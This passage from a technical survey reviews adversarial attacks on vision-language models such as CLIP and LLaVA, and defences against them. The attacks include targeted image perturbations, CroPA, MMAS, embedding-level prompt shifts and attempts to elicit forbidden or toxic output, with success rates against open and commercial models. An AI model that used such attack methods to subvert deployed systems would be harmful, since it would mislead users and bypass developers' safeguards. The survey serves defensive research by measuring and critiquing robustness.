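Each training image $x_i$ has a prompt $t_i$ for its class, such as "This is a photo of a dog". MMCoA makes an altered image $x'_i$ with PGD and an altered prompt $t'_i$ with BERT-Attack, then computes two losses. The image loss is essentially TeCoA's and matches the altered image with the clean prompts. The text loss uses the clean image and the altered prompts instead:

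$$L_{\text{text}}=-\mathbb{E}_i\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x_i),\psi(t'_i))/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(x_i),\psi(t'_k))/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The total loss weights the image and text losses equally. The text loss trains the model to match, for example, a clean photograph of a dog more closely to the altered dog prompt than to the altered prompts of other classes.

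Zhou and colleagues considered two other designs. One matches each altered input to its own clean version, but this does nothing to keep images aligned with texts. The other matches altered images with altered texts. They rejected it because they believed, without testing it, that two corrupted inputs offer "no useful guidance" to each other.

MMCoA never trains on pairs in which both the image and the text have been altered. Its protection against joint attacks therefore has to come from each encoder keeping the embeddings of altered inputs close to those of clean ones.

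The experiments use a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 1/255 and replace one token of each prompt. PGD takes 10 steps in training and 100 in testing.

### Results with familiar classes

In the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model on each of four datasets and tested it on new images from the same classes. The joint attack combines PGD and BERT-Attack without adapting either to the other. All figures are percentages.

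| Dataset | Classes | Method | Clean | Image attack | Text attack | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | TeCoA | 95.88 | 85.06 | 92.04 | 79.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | MMCoA | 96.17 | 84.55 | 96.16 | 84.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | TeCoA | 80.01 | 60.71 | 56.96 | 44.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | MMCoA | 81.51 | 59.50 | 75.38 | 55.13 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | TeCoA | 66.25 | 49.01 | 25.09 | 19.80 |
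| TinyImageNet | 200 | MMCoA | 76.11 | 53.97 | 54.13 | 39.19 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | TeCoA | 63.29 | 41.47 | 15.84 | 11.96 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | MMCoA | 67.79 | 46.58 | 41.34 | 30.02 |

On ImageNet, MMCoA has two and a half times TeCoA's accuracy under both text and joint attacks, and it is also more accurate under image attacks. On CIFAR-10, TeCoA already has 79.53% accuracy under the joint attack, so MMCoA adds only five percentage points.

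The number of classes explains much of this difference. Text attacks do more damage when there are more classes, so a defence for the text encoder has much more to recover. The text attack makes TeCoA lose 4% of its correct answers on CIFAR-10, 29% on CIFAR-100, 62% on TinyImageNet and 75% on ImageNet.

CIFAR-10 is also an easy test in another way. Fine-tuning CLIP on unaltered CIFAR-10 data raised its accuracy under the joint attack from 11.65% to 64.39%. The same kind of fine-tuning on ImageNet raised it only from 1.80% to 3.47%.

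### What each loss contributes

Zhou and colleagues also trained with each loss alone. These are the ImageNet results, in per cent.

| Training loss | Clean | Image attack | Text attack | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 59.16 | 0.79 | 13.65 | 1.80 |
| Image loss | 53.47 | 32.64 | 13.42 | 9.93 |
| Text loss | 51.54 | 3.14 | 50.75 | 8.01 |
| Both | 67.79 | 46.58 | 41.34 | 30.02 |

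Training with only the image loss or only the text loss protects mainly against that type of attack, and neither reaches 10% under the joint attack. Training with both reaches 30.02%. But adding the image loss to the text loss lowers the score under text attacks by nine points, and on the other three datasets, too, the text loss alone does better against text attacks than the two losses combined.

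The ablation probably overstates how much the text loss helps against image attacks. Accuracy rises from 32.64% with the image loss alone to 46.58% with both losses, a gain of about 14 points. But TeCoA, which uses essentially the same image loss, scores 41.47%, so the gain over TeCoA is about five points. Zhou and colleagues tuned TeCoA's learning rate and training length separately, which may explain why it scores about nine points higher than the model trained with the image loss alone.

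The joint attack is also weaker than it should be. The model trained with the text loss alone has 8.01% accuracy under the joint attack but 3.14% under the image attack. A joint attacker could leave the prompts unchanged, so this model's true accuracy under joint attacks is at most 3.14%. The joint attack is probably weaker because PGD steers the image towards a wrong prompt, which BERT-Attack then changes. All the joint figures, including MMCoA's 30.02%, are therefore upper limits that a better-coordinated attack could lower.

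### Familiar prompts and new datasets

The ImageNet test uses new photographs but the same 1,000 class prompts as training. BERT-Attack mostly replaces the class name with one of ten words that BERT proposes. BERT doesn't change during training, so it proposes the same words for a given prompt in every epoch. MMCoA can therefore learn many of the exact substitutions used in the test, which may account for part of its 41.34%.

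Many of these substitutions also make the prompt wrong, so the text loss may train CLIP to match photographs of dogs with "This is a photo of a cat". This may be why the text loss alone lowers clean ImageNet accuracy by almost eight points. Adding the image loss more than reverses the drop, plausibly because it still trains CLIP to match images with their correct class names.

Datasets with other class names are a better test of whether the text encoder has learned something general. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on 14 other datasets. They report an average accuracy under the joint attack of 19.96% with TeCoA and 22.00% with MMCoA, but those averages include ImageNet. Without it, the averages are 20.5% and 21.9%, which reduces the gain from 2.0 points to 1.4.

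MMCoA did better than TeCoA on 10 of the 14 datasets, including TinyImageNet and STL-10, whose images come from ImageNet. On DTD, a set of texture photographs, its accuracy was 7.71%, about half of TeCoA's 15.05%. MMCoA scored 22.89% on ImageNet in this experiment, compared with 30.02% in another experiment with the same training data and budgets. Zhou and colleagues do not explain the difference, which is several times larger than the average gain on the new datasets.

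Joint training had a larger relative advantage when there was less training data. With 50 ImageNet images per class, MMCoA averaged 18.46% over all 15 datasets and TeCoA averaged 15.00%. With five images per class, the averages were 9.84% and 6.43%.

Against text attacks alone, none of the methods improved much on the original CLIP on new classes. When Zhou and colleagues used only one or five images per class, ordinary fine-tuning on clean data did best. They conclude that altered text may be poor training data if the model will face very different classes. This result would also be expected if the text loss mainly taught the encoder to handle particular class names.

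### MMCoA under Co-Attack

Attacking the image and text separately does not show how well MMCoA withstands a coordinated attack. Zhou and colleagues partly address this by testing it against Co-Attack, which adapts the image to the altered text. The table compares results under the two joint attacks, in per cent.

| Dataset | TeCoA, separate | TeCoA, Co-Attack | MMCoA, separate | MMCoA, Co-Attack |
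|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.53 | 85.58 | 84.52 | 87.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.34 | 48.13 | 55.13 | 60.40 |
| TinyImageNet | 19.80 | 17.94 | 39.19 | 22.88 |

MMCoA still performs best on all three datasets, but Co-Attack is a weaker test on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where it does less damage than the separate attacks. Unlike PGD on the classification loss, Co-Attack does not take the other classes into account.

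On TinyImageNet, Co-Attack is the much stronger attack against MMCoA and cuts its lead over TeCoA from 19 points to 5. Zhou and colleagues give no Co-Attack result for models fine-tuned and tested on the full ImageNet, where MMCoA's advantage under text attacks was also large. The TinyImageNet result suggests that Co-Attack could remove much of MMCoA's gain under the joint attack there too.

The ImageNet models were also tested on COCO retrieval, with an image budget of 2/255. Under Co-Attack, Recall@1 for finding a caption was 13.22% with MMCoA and 10.94% with TeCoA. For finding an image, it was 7.39% with MMCoA and 7.40% with TeCoA. Training on class prompts therefore gave little extra protection for captions.

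### Joint training on captions

Waseda, Tejero-de-Pablos and Echizen (2024), in *Multimodal Adversarial Defense for Vision-Language Models by Leveraging One-To-Many Relationships*, trained directly on captions. Their method, MAT (multimodal adversarial training), uses the pairing that Zhou and colleagues rejected. For a photograph $x$ with caption $S$, it first picks a one-word replacement and then alters the image to match the new caption as badly as possible:

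$$S'=\arg\min_{S'}\cos(\phi(x),\psi(S')),\qquad x'=\arg\min_{x'}\cos(\phi(x'),\psi(S')).$$

It then updates both encoders so that $x'$ and $S'$ match each other better than they match the other altered inputs in the batch. The image budget is 2/255.

The table shows Recall@1, as a percentage, for finding a caption on Flickr30k with CLIP ViT-B/16. Waseda and colleagues adapted TeCoA to retrieval by training both encoders on altered images and clean captions. MAT+ adds the four other captions that people wrote for each training image.

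| Training | Clean | PGD, image | BERT-Attack, text | Co-Attack | SGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.1 | 11.9 | 75.4 | 11.0 | 0.6 |
| FARE | 75.9 | 69.7 | 53.2 | 41.8 | 27.1 |
| TeCoA for retrieval | 83.1 | 77.7 | 64.7 | 52.9 | 27.5 |
| MAT | 83.7 | 77.4 | 72.2 | 56.9 | 37.5 |
| MAT+ | 85.7 | 82.0 | 77.6 | 63.3 | 45.6 |

MAT matches TeCoA under image attacks and beats it by 10 points under SGA, the strongest joint attack in the test. Training on altered images paired with altered texts can therefore help, at least in retrieval. A likely reason is that a caption still describes most of the photograph after one word changes, whereas a class prompt that loses its class name has little left to match the image. Neither group compared the two pairings on the same task.

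MAT's results are weaker against text attacks alone. Under BERT-Attack, a model with ordinary fine-tuning still finds the right caption more often than one trained with MAT (75.4% compared with 72.2%), because it starts from a higher clean score. On the larger COCO dataset, the MAT model does better, at 42.9% compared with 36.9%.

Searching for the most damaging word during training also seems to matter little. When Waseda and colleagues replaced BERT-Attack in training with simple random edits, such as deleting or swapping words, Recall@1 under the SGA attack fell only from 37.5% to 35.5%, and each training step took 41% as long as with BERT-Attack. LEAF's random typos achieved more than half of the gain from a full search.

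The image objective matters much more. If the training attack pushes the image away from its own clean embedding instead of away from the caption, Recall@1 under SGA drops to 16.2%.

### Many captions per image

A caption describes only part of a photograph. One person might write "a man with glasses", while another mentions his orange hat. Waseda and colleagues argue that training on one caption per image therefore teaches the model to match each image with too narrow a range of texts. They tried several ways of adding more captions.

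Captions written by people helped CLIP most, raising Recall@1 under SGA by eight points on Flickr30k. Captions from InternVL, a generative VLM, raised it by about three points, and simple word edits by about two. Extra images helped less consistently. Standard distortions lowered the score by two points, while variations generated from the original photograph and its caption raised it by two. With ALBEF, these generated images helped even more than human captions.

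Waseda and colleagues conclude that added images or captions work best if they match the caption or image they are paired with, differ from the original and still resemble the rest of the data. Captions written by people meet all three conditions, but most image-text data from the web has only one caption per image.

The extra captions also add training data, which could explain the gain by itself. In a controlled test on COCO, training on 30,000 image-text pairs gave 10.8% under SGA. Adding 60,000 new images and 60,000 new captions, each used in only one pair, raised this to 15.5%. Pairing the same additions with the original images and captions, so that each had several partners, gave 16.3%. Most of the improvement in robustness therefore came from the additional data. The multiple pairings raised clean Recall@1 more, from 50.2% to 54.6%.

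*Quality Text, Robust Vision* also trains on captions, but it uses them only to guide the attack on the image and does not alter the text.

### Subspace alignment

Dong and colleagues' method, AoS (alignment of subspaces), uses groups of inputs instead of single pairs. It makes 20 augmented copies of each training image. For each class, it uses 20 rewordings of the prompt, such as "Here is a picture of a dog", and 20 negated versions, such as "This is not a picture of a dog".

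The embeddings of a group vary mostly along a few directions, which span a subspace. AoS summarises them in a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, scaled so that its eigenvalues sum to 1, and then computes

$$\psi_\eta(\Sigma)=I-(I-\Sigma)^\eta,\qquad d^2(\Sigma,\Sigma')=\|\psi_\eta(\Sigma)-\psi_\eta(\Sigma')\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared matrix entries. With $\eta=10$, an eigenvalue of 0.5 becomes 0.999 and one of 0.01 becomes about 0.10. The formula thus keeps the main directions, nearly ignores the minor ones, and avoids a slower exact calculation. Training moves an image's subspace towards that of its class and away from those of the other classes and the negated prompts. Another term pulls the attacked image and text embeddings back towards the clean ones after every PGD step.

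The attack used in training alters images and prompts together. Unlike BERT-Attack, it changes the prompt by shifting the vectors of the context words, "This is a photo of a", by up to 0.0002 per value, so the altered prompt can't be typed as text. It leaves the class name unchanged. Dong and colleagues update only the image encoder, so an altered prompt gets the same embedding as it would in the original CLIP.

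They nevertheless tested AoS against text and joint attacks. The table shows average robust accuracy in per cent. GBDA is a text attack that uses gradients to choose words.

| Method | Clean | BERT-Attack | GBDA | Co-Attack | SGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.62 | 36.22 | 34.97 | 25.87 | 25.14 |
| FARE | 59.67 | 35.76 | 35.08 | 25.10 | 24.87 |
| AoS | 61.70 | 40.83 | 40.37 | 30.24 | 29.51 |

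AoS leads by four to five points under every attack, but its clean accuracy is also nine points above TeCoA's. BERT-Attack removes 34% of AoS's clean accuracy and 31% of TeCoA's, and Co-Attack removes about half of each. AoS's lead over TeCoA therefore comes more from higher clean accuracy than from resistance to altered text. AoS does seem to resist text attacks better than FARE, which loses 40% under BERT-Attack. The ablations do not test the text perturbation separately, so its contribution is unknown.

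*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, a follow-up from the same group, also perturbs images and prompts together in training. Models trained only on specific classes resist attacks on broader categories poorly, and those attacks often cause errors on the specific classes too, so the method adds broader categories to training. A picture of a wolf must also match "canine" and "mammal". *Attention-Guided Hierarchical Defense for Multimodal Attacks in Vision-Language Models* reports that attacks shift the model's attention within and between image and text, and trains the model to keep that attention aligned.

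### Cost and clean accuracy

Joint training can take less time than image-only training, but so far it has done so by using weaker attacks. A MAT training step takes 8.79 seconds, compared with 10.29 for the retrieval version of TeCoA and 1.13 for ordinary fine-tuning. MAT is faster than TeCoA because it uses 2 PGD steps instead of 10. With 10 PGD steps, each MAT training step takes 17.22 seconds, and the model gains only one point under SGA while its clean Recall@1 falls from 83.7% to 79.9%. Using CLIP's full training loss to choose the words for the text attack would take 460.7 seconds per training step.

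MMCoA needs longer training because it is harder to fit. In the experiment with 50 images per class, Zhou and colleagues trained it for 28 epochs and TeCoA for 10. An epoch on all of ImageNet took 2.25 hours on four GPUs. Dong and colleagues report that AoS takes 96 minutes per epoch on eight faster GPUs. It saves time by applying one perturbation to an image and all its copies. Perturbing each one separately would take 243 minutes per epoch and raise robust accuracy under AutoAttack by less than 0.1 points.

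The loss of clean accuracy comes mostly from fine-tuning and altered images, not from adding altered text. After training on ImageNet, MMCoA averaged 54.62% on clean images over the 15 datasets, TeCoA 54.34% and ordinary fine-tuning 54.18%, compared with about 63% for the original CLIP. MAT and TeCoA also have nearly equal clean scores in retrieval. The methods differ more on some individual datasets. In classifying aircraft models, for example, accuracy fell from 19.98% to 13.86% with TeCoA and to 7.83% with MMCoA.

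Training on altered text can still be a disadvantage in a task with no text input. Waseda and colleagues trained BLIP, a model that can write captions, and attacked its input images. Its captions scored 74.4 on CIDEr after training with MAT and 77.8 with FARE. Adding human captions to MAT raised the score to 83.6.

### L2 noise and larger text budgets

None of these joint-training studies tests L2 noise. Zhou and colleagues define PGD for either norm but use only L-infinity in their experiments. When they raised the image budget from 1/255 to 2/255 and 4/255, MMCoA's accuracy declined gradually under both image and joint attacks. They kept the text budget at one token throughout. MMCoA and MAT train the image encoder on the same kind of perturbation as TeCoA, so there is no particular reason to expect them to resist L2 noise better.

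GBDA comes closest to a larger text budget because its original form has no fixed limit on the number of changed words. Dong and colleagues do not say what limit they used. In their test, GBDA did only slightly more damage than BERT-Attack.

MMCoA and MAT also don't train on character edits. Like most text defences, as Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues note, they concentrate on replaced tokens. Training BERT on replaced words made it no more robust to typos, so these models may well remain vulnerable to a single misspelling. LEAF's training on character edits could replace BERT-Attack in either method. Random word edits worked in MAT, which suggests that even a version that takes little compute might help.

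## Attacks on models that answer in words

Retrieval and zero-shot classification produce a ranking, so it is clear when an attack has changed the result. A generative VLM generates free text, which can be right or wrong in many ways, and the user can ask anything about the picture. The language model also receives the question directly, so hardening the image encoder does not protect against changes to the question.

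### Any wrong answer or one chosen answer

Let $q$ be the question about an image $x$, and let $y$ be an answer made up of the tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ The usual loss is

$$L(x,q,y)=-\sum_t \log P(y_t\mid y_{<t},x,q).$$

An untargeted attack raises this loss for the correct answer, while a targeted attack lowers it for a chosen answer $y^*$.

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, measured how much harder targeted attacks are than untargeted ones. Their attack needs only the weights of the image encoder, which make up 1.6% to 18% of the weights in the four open models they tested. The untargeted version pushes the image's embedding away from its starting point. The targeted version pulls it towards the embedding of a second photograph, chosen at random. Another language model judges whether the new description differs from the original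 (untargeted) or fits the second photograph (targeted). The table gives success rates in per cent at an L-infinity budget of 0.05, or about 13/255.

| Model | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7 | 9.2 |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8 | 41.2 |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8 | 26.4 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0 | 2.0 |

Zini and colleagues' attack may have been too weak to support their conclusion that Phi-3.5-Vision is highly robust to targeted attacks. When they quadrupled the budget, the attack's success rate on this model fell from 2.0% to 1.6%. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the success rate of the best possible attack could not have fallen. They also ran only 50 steps, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues ran 10,000 in their targeted attacks on LLaVA.

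Success rates also depend on how a study compares the model's output with the reference text. The 2024 study of cross-prompt attacks described below counts a targeted attack as successful only if the output matches the target exactly. It counts an untargeted attack as successful if the output differs at all from the answer to the clean image, so a harmless rewording could count as a success. This makes untargeted success rates hard to compare across papers.

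### The image and the question as separate routes

Attacks on the image seem to work mainly through the encoder. Malik and colleagues prepared adversarial images on one version of LLaVA and tested them on versions with other encoders but the same kind of language model. At 8/255, images prepared on the version with the ordinary CLIP encoder lowered its COCO caption score to 2.0. The same images left the version with FARE⁴ at 114.1, close to its clean score of about 118. The images did not transfer even though the attack used gradients from the whole model, including the language model.

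This explains why replacing the encoder helps so much against altered images, and why one weak component can undo the benefit. Malik and colleagues built a LLaVA model with two encoders, the ordinary CLIP and the robust AdvXL-G. Under attack at 4/255, the caption score was 93.2 with the robust encoder alone, 12.4 with CLIP alone and 18.1 with both. With both encoders, the attacker could still mislead the model through CLIP.

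An attacker can also alter the question. Yin and colleagues changed some of the OFA model's answers by replacing single words, though some of those changes may be legitimate. Changing "What colour is the dog?" to "What colour is the ball?", for example, also changes the correct answer. An attacker who can add text has even more power. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, a typed instruction was enough to slant most of a model's answers. A model that follows instructions is supposed to respond to such text, so it is hard to define robustness without specifying whose instructions it should follow.

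### One image for many questions

An attacker who publishes an altered photograph does not know what people will ask about it. In *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) studied whether one altered image can force a model to give the same answer to many questions, which they call cross-prompt transferability.

The simplest attack optimises the image for a single prompt. A better version uses several prompts in turn. Their cross-prompt attack, CroPA, also changes the prompts during optimisation, in the direction that makes the attack harder:

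$$\min_{\|\delta_v\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \max_{\delta_t}\ L(x+\delta_v,\ q+\delta_t,\ y^*).$$

Here $\delta_v$ changes the pixels and $\delta_t$ shifts the prompt's token vectors. Suppose the target answer is "unknown". At each step, CroPA picks one of ten prompts and adjusts the image to make "unknown" more likely. Every few steps, it also shifts that prompt's vectors to make "unknown" less likely, so the image perturbation has to work against a harder prompt. This resembles adversarial training, except that it makes the image perturbation robust instead of the model.

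When the optimisation ends, CroPA discards the prompt changes and keeps only the image. The table shows how often (in per cent) OpenFlamingo then answered ordinary prompts with exactly "unknown". The image budget was 16/255.

| Test prompts | One prompt | Ten prompts | CroPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that suit any image | 24 | 67 | 92 |
| Questions about the particular image | 39 | 86 | 98 |
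| Classification | 21 | 64 | 70 |
| Captioning | 5 | 31 | 34 |
| Average | 22 | 62 | 74 |

Most of the improvement comes from using ten prompts instead of one. But the prompt shifts add a gain that more prompts do not, because adding ordinary prompts helps little after about ten. CroPA also needs fewer steps. It passed 60% within 500 steps, while the ten-prompt attack needed more than 1,000.

Success also depends on the target text. CroPA's average success rate was 55% for "not sure" and 87% for "metaphor", although "not sure" is a much more natural answer to a question about a picture. Luo and colleagues found no clear link between the success rate and the target's meaning, length or frequency.

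CroPA alters the prompt only while optimising the image, and does so to make the attack harder. The model then receives the altered image with an unaltered question. In a joint attack, the model also receives altered text, which helps the attacker. A high success rate for CroPA is therefore evidence of weakness to altered images, not to altered text.

The attack requires the model's weights and a new perturbation for each photograph. When Luo and colleagues tested perturbations on new images as well as new prompts, the success rate was close to zero. It was also close to zero when perturbations were transferred between models with very different architectures, and only about 10% between the related models BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP.

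Luo and colleagues converted each shifted token vector back into the token with the most similar vector, and always got the original token. The shifts had affected the optimisation but did not correspond to different words. This is not a problem for CroPA, which discards the shifts, but it would be for an attack that needs them at test time.

### Multi-Modal Adversarial Synergy

Fang, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, combine an image perturbation with a prompt perturbation that helps the attacker. Their method, Multi-Modal Adversarial Synergy (MMAS), looks for a single pair of perturbations that works across many images and prompts:

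$$\min_{\delta_v,\delta_t}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,q}\big[L(x+\delta_v,\ q+\delta_t,\ y^*)\big]+\lambda R,\qquad \|\delta_v\|_\infty\le\epsilon_v,\quad \|\delta_t\|_2\le 0.5.$$

MMAS perturbs the image by repeating a small texture patch across it. The paper gives the image budget as 8/255 in one place and 16/255 in another. The L2 limit applies to the prompt's embedding, so MMAS does not test L2 noise on images. The attack estimates gradients by adding random noise to the inputs and observing how the loss changes, over 70,000 queries.

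The term $R$ is the magnitude of the product of the image gradient and the text gradient, and is meant to make the two perturbations reinforce each other. As printed, however, the formula minimises this magnitude, which favours small or unrelated gradients, the opposite of the alignment that Fang and colleagues describe.

They tested LLaVA, MiniGPT-4, Flamingo and BLIP-2 on classification, captioning and two kinds of question. The images came from COCO, VQAv2 and the image generator DALL-E 3. Most results are scores for how similar the output is to the target phrase "I am sorry", not success rates, and ordinary answers get a fairly high score. On COCO, LLaVA averaged 0.356 without an attack and 0.883 under MMAS.

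An ablation on LLaVA with the DALL-E 3 images separates the contributions of image and text. The scores are similarities to the target.

| Version | Classification | Captioning | General questions | Specific questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.310 | 0.420 | 0.472 | 0.495 | 0.424 |
| Image only | 0.756 | 0.752 | 0.438 | 0.829 | 0.693 |
| Text only | 0.624 | 0.741 | 0.543 | 0.816 | 0.681 |
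| Both, without joint optimisation | 0.796 | 0.823 | 0.710 | 0.841 | 0.793 |
| Both, with joint optimisation | 0.835 | 0.896 | 0.854 | 0.903 | 0.872 |

On average, the image perturbation alone raises the score by 0.27 and the text perturbation alone by 0.26. Together they raise it by 0.37, or by 0.45 with joint optimisation, which is less than the sum of the separate effects. The exception is general questions, where the image perturbation alone has no effect in the intended direction and the text perturbation alone has little, but the two together raise the score by 0.38.

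But the image-only version is a weak baseline. Fang and colleagues also tested two image-only attacks from earlier work on the same model and images, which averaged 0.822 and 0.792. MMAS, which also alters the text, improves on the better of them by only 0.05.

The score differences in the main results are also a reason for caution. Fang and colleagues compared MMAS with these two attacks on 12 combinations of model and dataset. In nine of the 12, the better of the two attacks scored exactly 0.050 below MMAS and exactly 0.030 above the other attack on all four tasks. Separate measurements would normally differ by irregular amounts, so the results need independent replication before they can support conclusions about how image and text attacks interact.

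### Can anyone type the text perturbation?

The text half of MMAS adds a vector to the prompt's embedding. The paper includes no step that turns the result into words, so, as described, the altered prompt can't be typed. Luo and colleagues' decoding test suggests that choosing the nearest words might restore the original prompt.

The paper is also inconsistent about when it uses the text perturbation. It says in a single sentence that the perturbation is used only in training and that the final attack applies it to all prompts. The text-only row of the ablation makes sense only if the perturbation is present at test time. But then the attacker must be able to change vectors inside the model, which conflicts with the paper's assumption that the attacker can only send queries and read the answers. A practical version would have to search for actual words and measure its success again with them.

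The same problem affects the paper's test on commercial models. Fang and colleagues prepared adversarial examples on LLaVA and report success rates of 41.3% on Gemini 2.0, 37.9% on GPT-4o and 49.6% on Claude 3.5. CroPA reached at most 8.5% on the same models. Users of these services can send images and words but not embeddings, and Fang and colleagues do not explain how the text perturbation reached the models. The figures may therefore reflect the image perturbation alone. All three models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about the commercial models of December 2026.

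### What the 2026 evaluations measure

Other evaluations from 2026 concentrate on altered images. The table compares their threat models with that of MMAS.

| Study | Models | Attacker's access | L-infinity budget | L2 image test | Altered text | Joint test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, OpenFlamingo | Mostly full weights | 4/255 and 8/255 in the main tests | No | No | No |
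| *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning* | LLaVA-1.5 | Full weights | 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 | No | No | No |
| Zini and colleagues | Four open models | Encoder weights | 0.05 to 0.20 | No | No | No |
| Fang and colleagues | Four open models, three commercial | Queries, transfer | 8/255 or 16/255 | No | Embeddings only | Embeddings only |

Malik and colleagues also tested their model against attacks in the style of Carlini and Wagner, whose original method minimises the L2 norm, but they kept the L-infinity budget of 8/255. The model did about as well as it did under APGD. This is evidence that its robustness does not depend on one attack algorithm, but not that it extends to other budgets.

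Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, add captions to FARE's training. For an attacked image $z$ with caption $S$, their method, DAFT, finds the wrong caption $S^-$ in the batch whose embedding is most similar to the image's. With $x$ for the clean image, the loss is

$$\max\big(\cos(\phi(z),\psi(S^-))-\cos(\phi(z),\psi(S))+0.2,\ 0\big)+0.5\,\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)-\phi(z)\|_2^2.$$

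The first term is zero only if the image's similarity with the right caption exceeds its similarity with the closest wrong one by at least 0.2. If an attacked photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.25 with its own caption and 0.20 with the closest wrong one, the difference is 0.05 and the first term contributes 0.15. The second term is FARE's loss. The text encoder stays frozen and the captions remain unaltered.

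All the fine-tuned encoders in the next table were trained on COCO instead of the usual ImageNet. The scores are for LLaVA under staged attacks, averaged over two captioning datasets (CIDEr) and four question-answering datasets (accuracy in per cent).

| Encoder | Captions, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Answers, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 102.4 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 55.3 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
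| TeCoA | 64.7 | 26.6 | 20.9 | 12.6 | 43.0 | 26.1 | 21.3 | 16.0 |
| FARE | 82.7 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 18.8 | 48.1 | 29.0 | 23.6 | 15.2 |
| DAFT | 80.8 | 41.5 | 32.7 | 20.6 | 47.5 | 30.1 | 24.5 | 16.6 |

DAFT beats FARE by about two points on captions and one on answers at every attack budget, with slightly lower clean scores. Most of DAFT's robustness comes from FARE's term. With the caption term alone, the average caption score at 2/255 was 30.1. The score fell to 6.7 when Wang, Zhang and colleagues chose the least similar caption in the batch as the wrong caption, instead of the most similar one. This was probably because the right caption already had a sufficient lead, so the caption term barely trained the encoder.

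These gains are much smaller than the gain Malik and colleagues got from an encoder of the same size trained adversarially on web data.

### Adversarial training of the language model

Malik and colleagues then kept that robust encoder fixed and trained LLaVA's projection network and language model on images altered with three PGD steps at 4/255.

This training raised the average caption score under the staged attacks at 8/255 from 41.6 to 43.5, and accuracy on questions from 25.9% to 30.2%. On clean images, the caption score fell from 96.1 to 92.1 and accuracy fell from 51.9% to 49.4%. LLaVA with FARE⁴ answered 14.2% of the questions correctly under the same attack. Most of the improvement over FARE therefore came from the encoder, though the training also made the language model somewhat more robust to the remaining distortion in the image vectors.

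Updating the encoder as well lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1, perhaps because the short training run damaged features that the encoder had learned from far more data. Attacking images during the earlier stage of LLaVA's training, which connects the encoder to the language model, barely helped.

The robust versions also make fewer mistakes than LLaVA with FARE⁴ without an attack. On POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, the average F1 score (which combines false alarms and misses) was 86.4 with ordinary CLIP and 77.1 with FARE⁴. It was 83.4 with the robust encoder and 84.8 after adversarial training of the language model.

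This training teaches the language model to answer correctly when its image input is distorted, but it never alters the question, so there is no particular reason to expect it to help with a misspelled or reworded one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also leave the defence of the language component to future work.

### Attempts to elicit forbidden content

Some attackers want the model to produce text that its developer has forbidden. They often put no limit on the prompt, since it need not look natural. A defence that is robust only to one edited character or one replaced word therefore covers very little of this threat. The defender needs to know how often forbidden output appears when the attacker controls the image, the text or both. Malik and colleagues measured one part of this by pairing altered images with about 1,200 fixed prompts from a dataset of toxic text. At 16/255, an automatic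 classifier flagged 573 outputs from LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder, 274 with FARE⁴ and 217 with their own robust encoder. Adversarial training of the language model lowered the count further, to 196. At 128/255, where the changes are plainly visible, the classifier flagged 541 outputs with ordinary CLIP, 626 with FARE⁴, 271 with their robust encoder and 261 with adversarial training of the language model. FARE⁴ therefore did worse than no defence at this larger budget.

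The robust encoder provides most of the protection, and training the language model on altered images removes only another 4% to 10% of the toxic outputs. With both defences, the number of toxic outputs rises only from 196 to 261 when the image budget grows eightfold, which suggests that many of them are responses to the prompts themselves. Counting toxic outputs for the same prompts with unaltered images would show how many. Malik and colleagues did not optimise the text, alone or together with the image, and did not include hostile text in training. Their results support adversarial training as a partial defence against altered images, but do not measure its effect on text-only or combined attacks.

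## Defences applied at test time and proven guarantees

A test-time defence changes each incoming image or its prompt before CLIP gives an answer, without changing the model's weights as fine-tuning does. These defences usually keep more clean accuracy than fine-tuning. But most of their published scores come from tests where the attacker did not know about the defence, and a good score does not rule out a better attack. Randomised smoothing can rule out a successful attack, but only for small L2 perturbations.

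### Counterattacks: TTC and DOC

Test-time counterattack (TTC), from Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, uses an attack as a defence. It takes the incoming image $x$, which may already contain an attacker's noise, and looks for a second perturbation that moves the embedding as far as possible from its current position:

$$\delta_{\text{TTC}}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\ \|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2.$$

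If an attacker has pushed a photograph of a dog towards "cat", moving the image away from its attacked position may bring it back to "dog". The defender doesn't know the right class, so the formula has no term that moves the image towards it.

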